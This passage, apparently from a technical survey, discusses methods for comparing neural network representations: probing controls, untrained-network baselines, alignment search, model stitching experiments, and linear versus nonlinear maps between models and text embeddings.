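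For language models, the control target could be a random vector for each token in the vocabulary. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) uses a similar control, which gives each word a random vector of zeros and ones while keeping each grammatical feature as frequent as in the real data.

### The cost of reaching an accuracy

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using an online code, which is shorter when the probe can learn the labels from fewer examples. They used an untuned probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word embeddings.

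| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On layer 0, the code was shorter for the real tags than for the random ones in all ten probe designs, but accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them. Accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that word embeddings encode random tags better than grammar.

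Their variational code does include the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and training with it removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the tags. For the probe on layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 with the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 with the random ones. Researchers therefore don't have to choose the probe's size by hand.

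When the target is activations, the result depends on how precisely the map has to reproduce them. For example, if the target has 100 units of variance 1, recorded on 10,000 inputs, and adding a hidden layer of 100 units raises R² from 0.80 to 0.82, the total squared error falls by 20,000. With an assumed error variance of 0.2 per unit, which is what the linear map leaves, the better fit shortens the encoding of the activations by about 72,000 bits. The 10,000 additional weights take 160,000 bits to encode at 16 bits each, so the layer isn't worth adding. With an assumed variance of 0.05, the reduction is about 289,000 bits and the layer is worth adding. This problem doesn't arise with labels, because a predicted label is either right or wrong.

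### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argue in *Pareto Probing* that choosing probes only for accuracy or only for simplicity leads to absurd results. Under a weak assumption, a network's activations for a sentence contain as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, so the most accurate possible probe would measure the sentence rather than the network.

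Favouring the simplest probes is no better. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a widely used language model, with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position for the current word and 0 everywhere else. They limited linear probes by their nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $W$. When predicting parts of speech, simple probes did better on one-hot vectors than on BERT, and usually did better even on random vectors. A very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, which a one-hot vector encodes directly.

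Pimentel and colleagues therefore keep every probe that no other probe beats on both accuracy and complexity. These probes form a curve, the Pareto frontier, and the area under it (over a fixed range of complexity) summarizes how well a representation does. Even with this measure, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, appeared to encode more grammar than BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which depend too much on word identity. Models that use context did far better when the task was to work out the full grammatical structure of a sentence.

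If the current token accounts for most of the variance in a language model's layer, any source that reveals the token will predict that layer with a high R². A useful baseline is a table that predicts the layer's average activation for each token. A map from another network has to beat this table on new text before its score is evidence that the networks share any information about context.

The rank of $W$ is a reasonable measure of complexity for a probe, but not for a map between two networks, because it penalizes even a map that only reorders units. If the source has 1,000 uncorrelated units of equal variance and the target has the same units in a different order, the correct map has full rank, and a map of rank 10 explains only 1% of the variance.

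Another of their measures, which suits activations better, is the probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels. It shows how much the probe can memorize. The equivalent for activations is the training R² of a map fitted to shuffled rows. This is about 0.1 for a linear map from 1,000 units fitted on 10,000 inputs, and it approaches 1 for a map large enough to memorize every row. Plotting held-out R² against this number would put linear and nonlinear maps on the same axis.

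### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network can serve as a control if it has the same design and inputs as the trained one. If a probe does as well on the untrained network's activations as on the trained network's, the result didn't require training. The result may still depend partly on the network rather than on the probe alone, because an untrained network also transforms its input.

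Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones. Part-of-speech probes were 91.3% accurate on the embeddings, 95.7% on the random first layer and 97.8% on the trained first layer. The random layer thus achieved about two-thirds of the trained layer's gain over the embeddings, presumably because random weights still mix in information from neighbouring words.

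The measured gain from an untrained network also depends on the score. For constituents, which are phrases such as noun phrases, the variational code was 304 kbit shorter on the random first layer than on the embeddings, and 578 kbit shorter on the trained one. With the online code, the savings were 68 and 579 kbit. The random layer's saving was therefore over half of the trained layer's with the variational code, but about an eighth with the online code. Voita and Titov emphasize that the two codes agree in general. Here, both rank the trained layer best, but they differ on the size of the gap.

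Using an untrained network as the baseline for accuracy can also hide real differences. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe for parts of speech was 96.3% accurate on an untrained network and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech, but selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. The probe on the untrained network probably relied more on word identity to reach similar accuracy.

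Usable information, which Xu and colleagues define relative to a family of predictors, offers a more careful way to use such a baseline. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* uses a conditional version, which measures what a source $X$ adds to another variable $W$. It is the drop from $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid W)$, when the predictor sees only $W$, to $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,W)$, when it sees both.

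Let $X$ be network A's activations, $Y$ network B's, and $W$ those of an untrained copy of A. For linear maps, the conditional information is proportional to the rise in R² when the map predicts $Y$ from $X$ and $W$ together instead of $W$ alone. If $W$ alone gives an R² of 0.40 and $X$ and $W$ together give 0.75, A's training has added 0.35.

This control works only for small maps. Even an untrained layer often determines the input, so a large enough map could compute B from $W$ alone, and $X$ would add nothing. With no limit on the map, usable information becomes ordinary Shannon information, and the difference between a trained and an untrained network largely disappears.

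Usable information also has a version for single inputs, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes. For activations with normally distributed errors of variance $\sigma^2$, it is

$$\frac{\lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2-\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average activation and $\hat y$ the map's prediction. It is negative for an input on which the map does worse than the average. Researchers could use it to find the photographs on which two networks disagree, which a single R² conceals.

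### A nonlinear probe on molecules

Steier's main experiment, on networks that predict the properties of molecules from their atoms, shows how much the choice of probe can matter. The probe predicts the HOMO–LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest unoccupied orbitals. The gap depends on the molecule's composition (which elements it contains, and in what proportions) and on its geometry.

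To measure only the geometric information, Steier fitted a linear map from six composition features to the activations, subtracted its predictions, and trained probes on the residuals. The table gives R² on held-out molecules for a linear probe and for one with two hidden layers.

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | 0.534 | 0.833 |
| ViSNet | 0.468 | 0.789 |
| MACE, pretrained on varied materials | 0.363 | 0.753 |
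| ANI-2x | 0.327 | 0.607 |
| SchNet | 0.260 | 0.470 |
| DimeNet++ | 0.241 | 0.345 |
| MACE, trained on small molecules only | 0.100 | 0.439 |

The nonlinear probe changes the scores a lot but barely changes the ranking. The score in the last row more than quadruples. Steier writes that this lifts the model from last place to fourth, but his table puts it sixth of seven. The other models keep their order.

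The details of the nonlinear probe can matter more. Training failed on ANI-2x's full layer of 1,008 units, so for this table Steier compressed the layer to 128 components, which keep 99.94% of the variance. Elsewhere he gives ANI-2x a score of 0.784 from earlier experiments with a slightly different procedure, which would put it third.

It is also unclear what the nonlinear probe detected. In a separate test, Steier probed the same leftover activations for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Linear probes scored about zero, as expected. Gradient-boosted trees, which are flexible predictors made of many small decision trees, scored between 0.68 and 0.95.

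The trees could do this because subtracting a linear prediction doesn't remove all the information about the predictor. Suppose a layer holds $c$, $c^2$ and $c^3$, where $c$ follows a standard normal distribution. Removing everything that $c$ predicts linearly leaves $u = c^2-1$ and $v = c^3-3c$. Both are uncorrelated with $c$, but $v/(u-2)$ equals $c$ exactly, except where $c^2 = 3$. Steier calls the trees' scores inflated. They are a misleading measure of geometry, but they correctly show that the residual still contained information about composition. Likewise, the residual of a linear map between two networks may contain only information that the source also has.

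This casts doubt on Steier's explanation of the jump from 0.100 to 0.439, which he attributes to geometric structure that only a nonlinear probe can read. Composition alone explains 0.389 of the variance in the gap, so recovering it could account for the whole 0.339 increase. Steier's test on pairs of molecules with the same formula avoids this problem, because composition can't help predict which molecule has the larger gap. A linear classifier was right for 66.5% of pairs with the small-molecule MACE and 94.6% with PaiNN. Nobody seems to have tried the nonlinear probe on those pairs, which would show how much of the jump comes from geometry.

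### Any algorithm fits any network

The strongest challenge to nonlinear maps comes from Sutter and colleagues, who map networks to algorithms rather than to other networks. They use distributed alignment search, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates through an invertible map. It then swaps the values of the coordinates that stand for the algorithm's variables between inputs. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

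Their theorem that a perfect map always exists depends on five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer is the clear winner for some setting of the activations.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
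- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Countably many inputs produce countably many activation vectors, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each vector a unique value in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, and the values of the algorithm's variables can be looked up from it. Swapping coordinates between inputs creates combinations that no input produces. The inverse map sends each of these combinations to an unused activation vector that leads the network to the same answer the algorithm gives. The third condition guarantees that there are always enough of these vectors.

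The map in this proof is in effect an infinite lookup table. It has to contain the algorithm's answers and the behaviour of the network's later layers, so its success isn't evidence that the network carries out the algorithm. Limiting the map to linear functions rules out this construction.

### Untrained networks pass

The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. In the experiments, the maps often worked on them anyway.

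In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must output whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are equal. The algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. With linear maps, intervention accuracy fell substantially in the network's third layer, which suggests that the earlier layers represent the two equalities. With a map of ten nonlinear layers, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the equalities are represented. For networks with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% in the best of five runs, although a yes-or-no answer is often right by chance.

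The other task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than with the untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suspect that long training confines these small models' activations to few directions, making the information harder to extract. Whatever the reason, a score that is higher before training than after it can't measure how well a model carries out the algorithm.

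### What the number of layers reveals

With the hidden width fixed at 64, Sutter and colleagues' maps for the 410-million-parameter model needed fewer nonlinear layers as training went on, and a linear map came close only at the end. Eight layers were enough even before training, and four were mostly enough too, apart from a dip at step 1,000. The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

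The success of the eight-layer map shows very little, since the map works just as well on an untrained model. The minimum number of layers a map needs to succeed is more informative. The model's design, the task and the width of the maps stay the same during training, so a fall in this number must come from changes in the activations. As the model learns, it does more of the computation that the map would otherwise have to do.

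The same comparison would help with pairs of networks. Suppose a map with one nonlinear layer predicts network B from trained network A with an R² of 0.8, and a map from an untrained copy of A needs eight layers of the same width to do as well. That would be good evidence that training brought A closer to B. If both maps needed two layers, we could infer little about what A had learned from the two-layer map's success. The number of layers is hard to interpret on its own because it also depends on their width, as the tent map shows.

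Allowing only linear maps may not fully avoid the problem. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the linear map's accuracy followed the model's accuracy more closely than the nonlinear maps' did. They see this as a reason to favour linear representations but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally. However, the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

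Researchers disagree about whether restricting the fit to linear maps would miss much. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a variable of an algorithm nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so. Sutter and colleagues count days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, as a nonlinear example. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since a linear map can read the two coordinates of a point on the circle but not its angle. Only the coordinates matter for prediction between networks, because a linear map can map the whole circle from one network to another.

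### Which inputs to hold out

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and caution that the theorem doesn't guarantee success on new inputs. The maps in their main experiments worked on held-out sentences. But when they trained on one set of names and tested on another, intervention accuracy was low.

An ordinary split into training and test sentences can miss this kind of memorization, just as a probe can still get Hewitt and Liang's random tags right on new sentences. The held-out inputs have to differ from the fitting data in whatever the map could have memorized. That means new words for a part-of-speech probe, and probably whole classes absent from the fitting data for a map between image classifiers.

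A map can also fail on a strict split when the relation between the networks is real. Armstrong and colleagues' linear maps failed badly on new domains of questions, yet a single linear map fitted on all nine domains worked almost as well as a separate map for each. A nonlinear map that fails on new classes may therefore have memorized the old ones, or the old classes may not have varied enough to determine the map. Refitting it on more classes and testing it on unseen ones would help distinguish these explanations. If the map has captured a relation between the networks, its score on unseen classes should rise as the fitting data become more varied.

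## Stitching experiments, in which one network runs on another's activations

Stitching tests whether a target network can use activations mapped from another network. Researchers feed the mapped activations into the target's remaining layers and measure how well the combined network does the task. R² measures how closely the mapped activations match the target's own, but not whether the target can use them.

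### How to stitch two networks

Take a source network A and a target network B, both already trained. Cut A after layer $i$ and keep the front, then cut B after layer $j$ and keep the back. Join them with a small stitching layer $s$, which turns A's activations into input for the rest of B. The stitched network computes

$$F(x) = B_{>j}\big(s(A_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Researchers freeze the weights of A and B, train only $s$, and measure the accuracy of $F$ on test data. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique for image networks in 2015. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) calls the difference between the test errors of $F$ and B the stitching penalty.

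The stitching layer is usually a linear map plus a constant. It applies the same map to every image position in a convolutional network and to every token in a transformer, so it can't move information between positions.

There are two main ways to train $s$. Direct matching fits $s$ to reproduce B's own activations at layer $j$, usually by least squares. This is the linear regression of the earlier sections, judged by accuracy instead of R². Task loss matching trains $s$ so that $F$ gives the right labels, or the same outputs as B, without using B's activations at layer $j$ as a target.

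### Which errors matter

Suppose the target layer has two uncorrelated units, $u$ with variance 100 and $v$ with variance 1. B's later layers don't use $u$ and classify inputs into two equally common classes by the sign of $v$. A map that reproduces $v$ exactly but predicts only the average of $u$ has an R² of 0.01, yet the stitched network is as accurate as B. If the map instead reproduces $u$ exactly and predicts only the average of $v$, R² rises to 0.99 but the stitched network's accuracy falls to chance.

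If the map makes a small error $e$ on some input, B's output changes by about $Je$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to layer $j$. All of $e$ lowers R², but only the part that changes the output affects the stitching result.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched together convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. They set the stitching layer to the least-squares solution and then trained it further on the task. In a ten-layer network, R² fell as the stitched network's outputs came closer to network B's. Least squares had already maximized R², so further training could hardly have raised it, but the map with the highest R² was clearly not the one that worked best.

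Direct matching still did fairly well at many layers, though it ruined accuracy at several. With task training, the worst stitches in a 20-layer ResNet kept 80% of B's accuracy, and most kept nearly all of it. Some map is essential, however, because without a stitching layer the loss was higher than if every class had been given the same probability. The average cross-entropy loss on ten classes was 4.7 for the ResNets and 7.0 for the ten-layer networks, compared with 2.3 for equal probabilities.

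Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, starting from a perfect copy, and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA while keeping the outputs correct. CKA dropped from 1 to below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses the similarity of two networks' kernels to bound the additional error from stitching. High similarity can therefore guarantee a good stitch, but the self-stitching experiment shows that it isn't necessary for one.

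Small errors can also grow as they pass through B. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched together DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Both are large image models with 24 layers. Direct matching left an average distance of about 0.001 at the cut but a much larger one at the final layer, especially when the cut was near the input.

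### Networks that stitch with little loss

Bansal and colleagues give the main argument for small stitching layers. They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers from different starting weights, including ResNets of several widths and depths, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. They also stitched networks that differed in training method, labels, amount of data, training time or width.

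| Source and target | Effect of stitching on error | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | rises by up to 3 points | varies, can be 0 |
| Self-supervised and supervised | rises by up to 5 points | 0.35–0.9 |
| More training data into less | falls | can be 0 |
| Wider into narrower | falls | 0.7–0.9 |

The self-supervised networks learned their features from unlabelled photographs and used labels only for their last layer. Even when a source network had learned only to tell animals from objects, or had trained with half its labels replaced by random ones, its first half worked about as well in a standard CIFAR-10 network as the standard network's own.

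A powerful stitching layer could learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues ran a control with an untrained source. The penalty was high at later layers, as expected if the stitching layer wasn't learning the task itself, and low at early layers, where the untrained and trained networks were also similar by CKA. Enlarging the stitching layer's kernel from 1×1 to 9×9, so that it could combine neighbouring positions, hardly changed the error between trained networks. Retraining all of B's later layers was a much worse test, because it could fail to distinguish a trained source from an untrained one.

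These controls show that the stitching layer can't build good late-layer features from poor inputs. But they don't show how much of the source's information passes through the layer, because a ten-class classifier needs very little of it.

### Late layers stitch into early ones

Bansal and colleagues compared only layers at the same depth. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of layers in each network into every block of all 16, which gave 256 ordered pairs of networks. Accuracy was close to 90% whenever layer $i$ of a source of length $I$ replaced layer $j$ of a target of length $J$ with $j/J \le i/I$, meaning that the target layer was proportionally no deeper than the source layer. They had expected a source layer to work only near the matching depth in the target. Stitching early layers into late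 ones worked badly.

This pattern makes sense if the stitching layer only has to pass on the class. A late layer has already separated the ten classes, so a linear map can usually send each class average to a chosen activation in an early layer of B, such as one that B reliably classifies as a truck. B then has to classify only ten prototypes. An early source layer hasn't separated the classes, and a linear map can't separate them either. So high accuracy can show that the source layer has separated the classes without showing that the two layers correspond.

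Hernandez and colleagues suspected a similar problem, which they called the hacking hypothesis. The stitching layer may produce activations that are unlike B's own but still lead to the right answers. Layers trained on the task usually produced activations further from B's than layers trained to match B's activations directly, but the gap was smaller than they had hoped, and they considered the test inconclusive.

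### Training on the task or on the activations

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then tested whether each measure matched layers by position, both between networks and within one network, where every layer should be most similar to itself. The table shows the percentage of correct matches.

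| Measure | ResNet, same network | ResNet, two networks | Transformer, same network | Transformer, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching, accuracy | 64 | 35 | 24 | 10 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 66 | 100 | 12 |
| Direct matching, size of error | 100 | 93 | 100 | 25 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 96 | 100 | 35 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 12.5 | 8 | 8 |

Under task loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. This may be partly a ceiling effect. If most stitches reach nearly full accuracy, which one scores highest is a matter of chance, and the test then provides little information about how the representations differ.

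Their other experiment doesn't have this weakness. For each layer, they trained a detector to separate B's activations on CIFAR-10 photographs from its activations on unrelated images, then ran it on stitched activations. With task loss matching, the detector nearly always distinguished the stitched activations from B's own, even though the stitched networks were accurate. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training had started from a perfect copy. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detector classified its activations as normal.

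Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend fitting the activations directly and then measuring accuracy. Across three datasets and two designs, differences in this measure had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with differences in how well linear probes could predict the class from the layers. For CKA, the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99.

They add that task loss matching can still show that two layers are *not* functionally similar, since it gives the stitch every chance to succeed. Mai and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. They used DINOv2 as the source and SigLIP2 as the target, with a cut after layer 2. A stitching layer trained on the task from a random start reached 25% accuracy on satellite photographs, but it reached 52% when they first trained it to reproduce SigLIP2's final features. The lower accuracy was a failure of training, but on its own it would have suggested that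 the two models were incompatible.

Direct matching has also produced the clearest results on language models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. The table shows the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
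|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every stitched model except GPT-2 small into medium was clearly worse than both of its parts. Chen and colleagues conclude that stitched models come close to the originals and that the weaker model limits them, but this describes only that one pair well. Running the larger Gemma on the smaller one's activations raised the loss by 0.92, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of 2.5. These models are linearly related, but the linear relation leaves out a good deal that the larger model uses.

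They also mapped the smaller model's activations into the larger one's space and back, which raised the loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence of similarity. The larger model's layer is wider, so a linear map into it can in principle be undone exactly, regardless of what the larger model has learned. The training objective also favored maps that undo each other.

### Networks that rely on different features

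A stitching layer that passes on only the class can join networks that have nothing else in common, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to classify greyscale handwritten digits and another to classify plain patches of colour. They then trained the stitching layer on the colour patches alone, so that the stitched network would output "0" for red, for example. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every point where they joined the two networks, compared with 99% for the digit network on digits.

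They even ran a stitching experiment without a source network. They drew a random vector for each class, added noise to make a cluster around it, and stitched the clusters into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Cut, from early to late | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clustered noise | 5% | 4% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76% of real ImageNet photographs, so by the usual criterion random noise represents ImageNet better than the network does. Smith and colleagues attribute this result to the clustering. In a similar experiment with digits, spreading the clusters out lowered the accuracy.

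They also stitched an ImageNet network into one trained to recognize ten birds by their song, with ten ImageNet classes standing in for the birds. Accuracy passed the birdsong network's own 78% only at the last cut, where it reached 88%. That cut keeps only the birdsong network's final linear classifier. A linear stitch followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, and unless the frozen weights are degenerate, training the stitch can produce any linear classifier the task needs. The 88% is therefore in effect the score of a linear probe on the ImageNet network. The same applies to every stitch at the last cut.

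Stitching does not always work well. A network trained on ImageNet pictures with scrambled textures, which forced it to rely on shape, reached at most 49% when stitched into the standard ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues suspect that the shape-reliant network was too weak a classifier.

They also dispute that a fall in error shows the source has better features. In their digit experiments, stitching could improve accuracy whichever of two networks was the source, and also when a network was stitched to itself. Two networks can't each be better than the other, so some of the gain must come from training the stitching layer. Bansal and colleagues are probably still right that more data gives better features, because this agrees with the accuracy of the original networks, but the fall in error alone doesn't establish it.

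### Stitching with images that the source can't tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a test that accounts for what each network is insensitive to. For every training photograph, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the source's activations at the cut nearly match those for the photograph. They train the stitching layer on these artificial images, using B's responses to them as the target, and evaluate it on ordinary photographs.

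Suppose the source recognizes cats by a coloured pixel added to every cat picture. Its artificial image must then contain the pixel but needn't contain a cat. A target that recognizes the cats themselves won't respond to this image as it does to a real picture of a cat, so the stitching layer learns the wrong correspondence and fails on photographs.

Athanasiadis and colleagues ran this experiment with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Under ordinary stitching, the pixel-reading source agreed closely with the target in the deep layers, whether they trained the stitch to match the target's outputs, its activations at the cut or those at all later layers. With the artificial images, agreement soon fell to chance. Agreement also declined in a sensible order, from a copy of the target, to a network with different starting weights, to one with self-supervised features, to the pixel reader. The artificial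 images made little difference when they trained the stitch on the correct labels, because that objective doesn't include the target's own response.

Direct matching alone therefore doesn't solve the problem of different features. In photographs that contain both a cat and its pixel, the two features occur together, so a map fitted to those photographs can't distinguish them. R² on held-out photographs of the same kind must have the same limitation.

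The new test may instead understate similarity. The artificial images look nothing like photographs to most networks, and two networks could agree on every natural image but respond differently to these. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the highest agreement between networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause mistakes. Ordinary networks agreed less, perhaps because each ignores different odd patterns that photographs never contain. The researchers tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that functional similarity has no ground truth.

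### Nonlinear stitching layers

Nearly all this work uses linear stitching layers. Some of it restricts them further, and *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) omits the layer for networks that shared the first part of their training. Mai and colleagues instead tested more flexible layers. They compared a linear stitching layer with one that has a hidden ReLU layer, and with a copy of the source's next transformer layer with small trainable changes. The table shows accuracy on the satellite photographs.

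| Source, target and stitch | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2, linear | 26.1 | 54.3 | 59.5 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2, one ReLU layer | 51.7 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2, transformer layer | 49.1 | 49.4 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2, linear | 50.3 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 71.9 |
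| SigLIP2 into DINOv2, one ReLU layer | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2, transformer layer | 48.3 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 65.0 |

The ReLU layer changed accuracy by less than four points in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the other, at layer 2 with DINOv2 as the source, it raised accuracy by 26 points. The relation there could be nonlinear, but the linear layer's training may have failed instead, since its 26.1% accuracy is close to the 25.1% that the ReLU version reached when its own training failed. The smaller differences are also uncertain, because the paper gives the ReLU layer's accuracy at layers 6 and 10 as 55.8% and 59.3% in one place and as 59.8% and 61.1% in another.

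As a control, Mai and colleagues also inserted the ReLU layer into each model on its own. With a linear classifier on top, DINOv2 alone was 46.7% accurate. Adding the layer at position 22 raised this to 69.9%, and stitching with SigLIP2 as the source raised it to 72.2%. So about 23 points of the gain came from the added layer learning the task, and about two came from SigLIP2.

### Depth of the stitch as a functional layer count

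A functional version of the order defined by Liang and colleagues could be the smallest number of nonlinear layers a stitch needs for the stitched network to perform about as well as the target. No one appears to have measured this number by comparing stitches with zero, one, two and more nonlinear layers of the same width.

The two counts can differ. Suppose the source activation is $x$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the target activations are $x$ and $x^2-1$. Reconstructing the target takes at least one nonlinear layer. If the rest of B uses only the sign of $x$, a linear stitch is perfect and the functional count is 0. If it instead depends on whether $x^2-1$ is positive, the best linear stitch is right 84% of the time, because it can detect large positive or large negative values of $x$, but not both. One layer of two ReLU units can compute $|x|-1$, which always has the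 same sign as $x^2-1$, so the functional count is 1. The stitch only needs to get the sign right, whereas a map scored by R² would need many more units to approximate $x^2-1$ closely.

This count would ignore nonlinear content that the target doesn't use, which is an advantage over R². But if the stitch were trained on labels, the count would be 0 for clustered noise at most layers of an ImageNet network. A deep enough stitch could also classify the images itself and pass B a prototype of the class. Training the stitch to match the target's activations at the cut and in all later layers, as Athanasiadis and colleagues do, would make this harder, because a prototype doesn't contain the differences between two photographs of the same class.

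The count would also need an untrained source network for comparison, as in the probing experiments by Sutter and colleagues. Stitching a network to itself at each depth would test whether the stitch was trained well, because the stitch can do this perfectly by copying its input. If a three-layer stitch can't rejoin a network to itself without loss, its failure to join two different networks isn't evidence that they differ.

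## Linear and nonlinear maps fitted to the same pair of systems

Fitting a linear map and a nonlinear map to the same data and comparing their scores is the most direct way to measure how nonlinear the relation between two systems is. Few studies have done this with everything else held equal. In those that come closest, the nonlinear map scores little or no better than the linear one. Larger gains come from studies in which the two fits also differ in other ways.

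### Translating text embeddings without paired examples

A text embedding is a list of numbers, often 768, that a network produces for a whole passage so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, 2025) translated one model's embeddings into another's without having both models' embeddings of any text. Ordinary regression can't do this because it needs both models' embeddings of the same texts. A thief with a stolen database of embeddings would face this problem.

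Their method, vec2vec, translates from model 1 to model 2 with the network

$$F_1 = B_2\circ T\circ A_1.$$

$A_1$ takes model 1's embeddings into a shared space, $T$ is a network used in both directions, and $B_2$ leads from the shared space to model 2. All three are nonlinear. Training combines four objectives:

- Additional networks try to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
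- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- An embedding that goes to the other model and back should also return unchanged.
- Dot products between pairs of embeddings should stay the same after translation.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, solved the same problem with a linear map:

1. Subtract the average embedding from each model's embeddings and scale them to length 1.
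2. Group each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and compute the cosine similarity between every two cluster centres. This gives one table for each model, $S^A$ and $S^B$. Then find the reordering $\pi$ of model B's clusters that maximizes $\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$. If A's football cluster is close to its tennis cluster and far from its tax-law cluster, the matching clusters in B should have the same pattern.
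3. Describe every embedding by its similarity to the matched centres, so that embeddings from the two models become comparable. Thirty repetitions of the clustering reduce the effect of bad matches.
4. Pair each embedding from A with the average of the 50 embeddings from B that have the most similar descriptions, and fit the best rotation or reflection to these pairs.
5. Apply the map, pair the results with their nearest neighbours in B, refit, and average the new map with the old one. After 50 to 100 rounds, make one last correction using 500 clusters.

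Because of the averaging, the final map is not exactly a rotation, but it is still linear. Dar used about 26,000 embeddings from each model and needed less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. vec2vec used a million from each and took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

The table shows how often the nearest of 8,192 target embeddings belonged to the right text, for some of the 20 ordered pairs of models. The "no map" column comes from a baseline by Jha and colleagues that leaves the source embeddings unchanged.

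| Source and target | No map | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR into E5 | 0% | 84% | 98% |
| E5 into GTR | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| GTE into GTR | 0% | 91% | 98% |
| Stella into GTR | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| Granite into GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| GTE into Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GTE, Stella and E5 are all built on the language model BERT, and their embeddings match at least 99% of texts without any mapping, so the six ordered pairs among them are not a useful test. On the other 14 pairs, vec2vec averages 95%, while mini-vec2vec, the linear map, averages 98% and is more accurate on ten. Dar took vec2vec's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning it, so differences of a point or two mean little.

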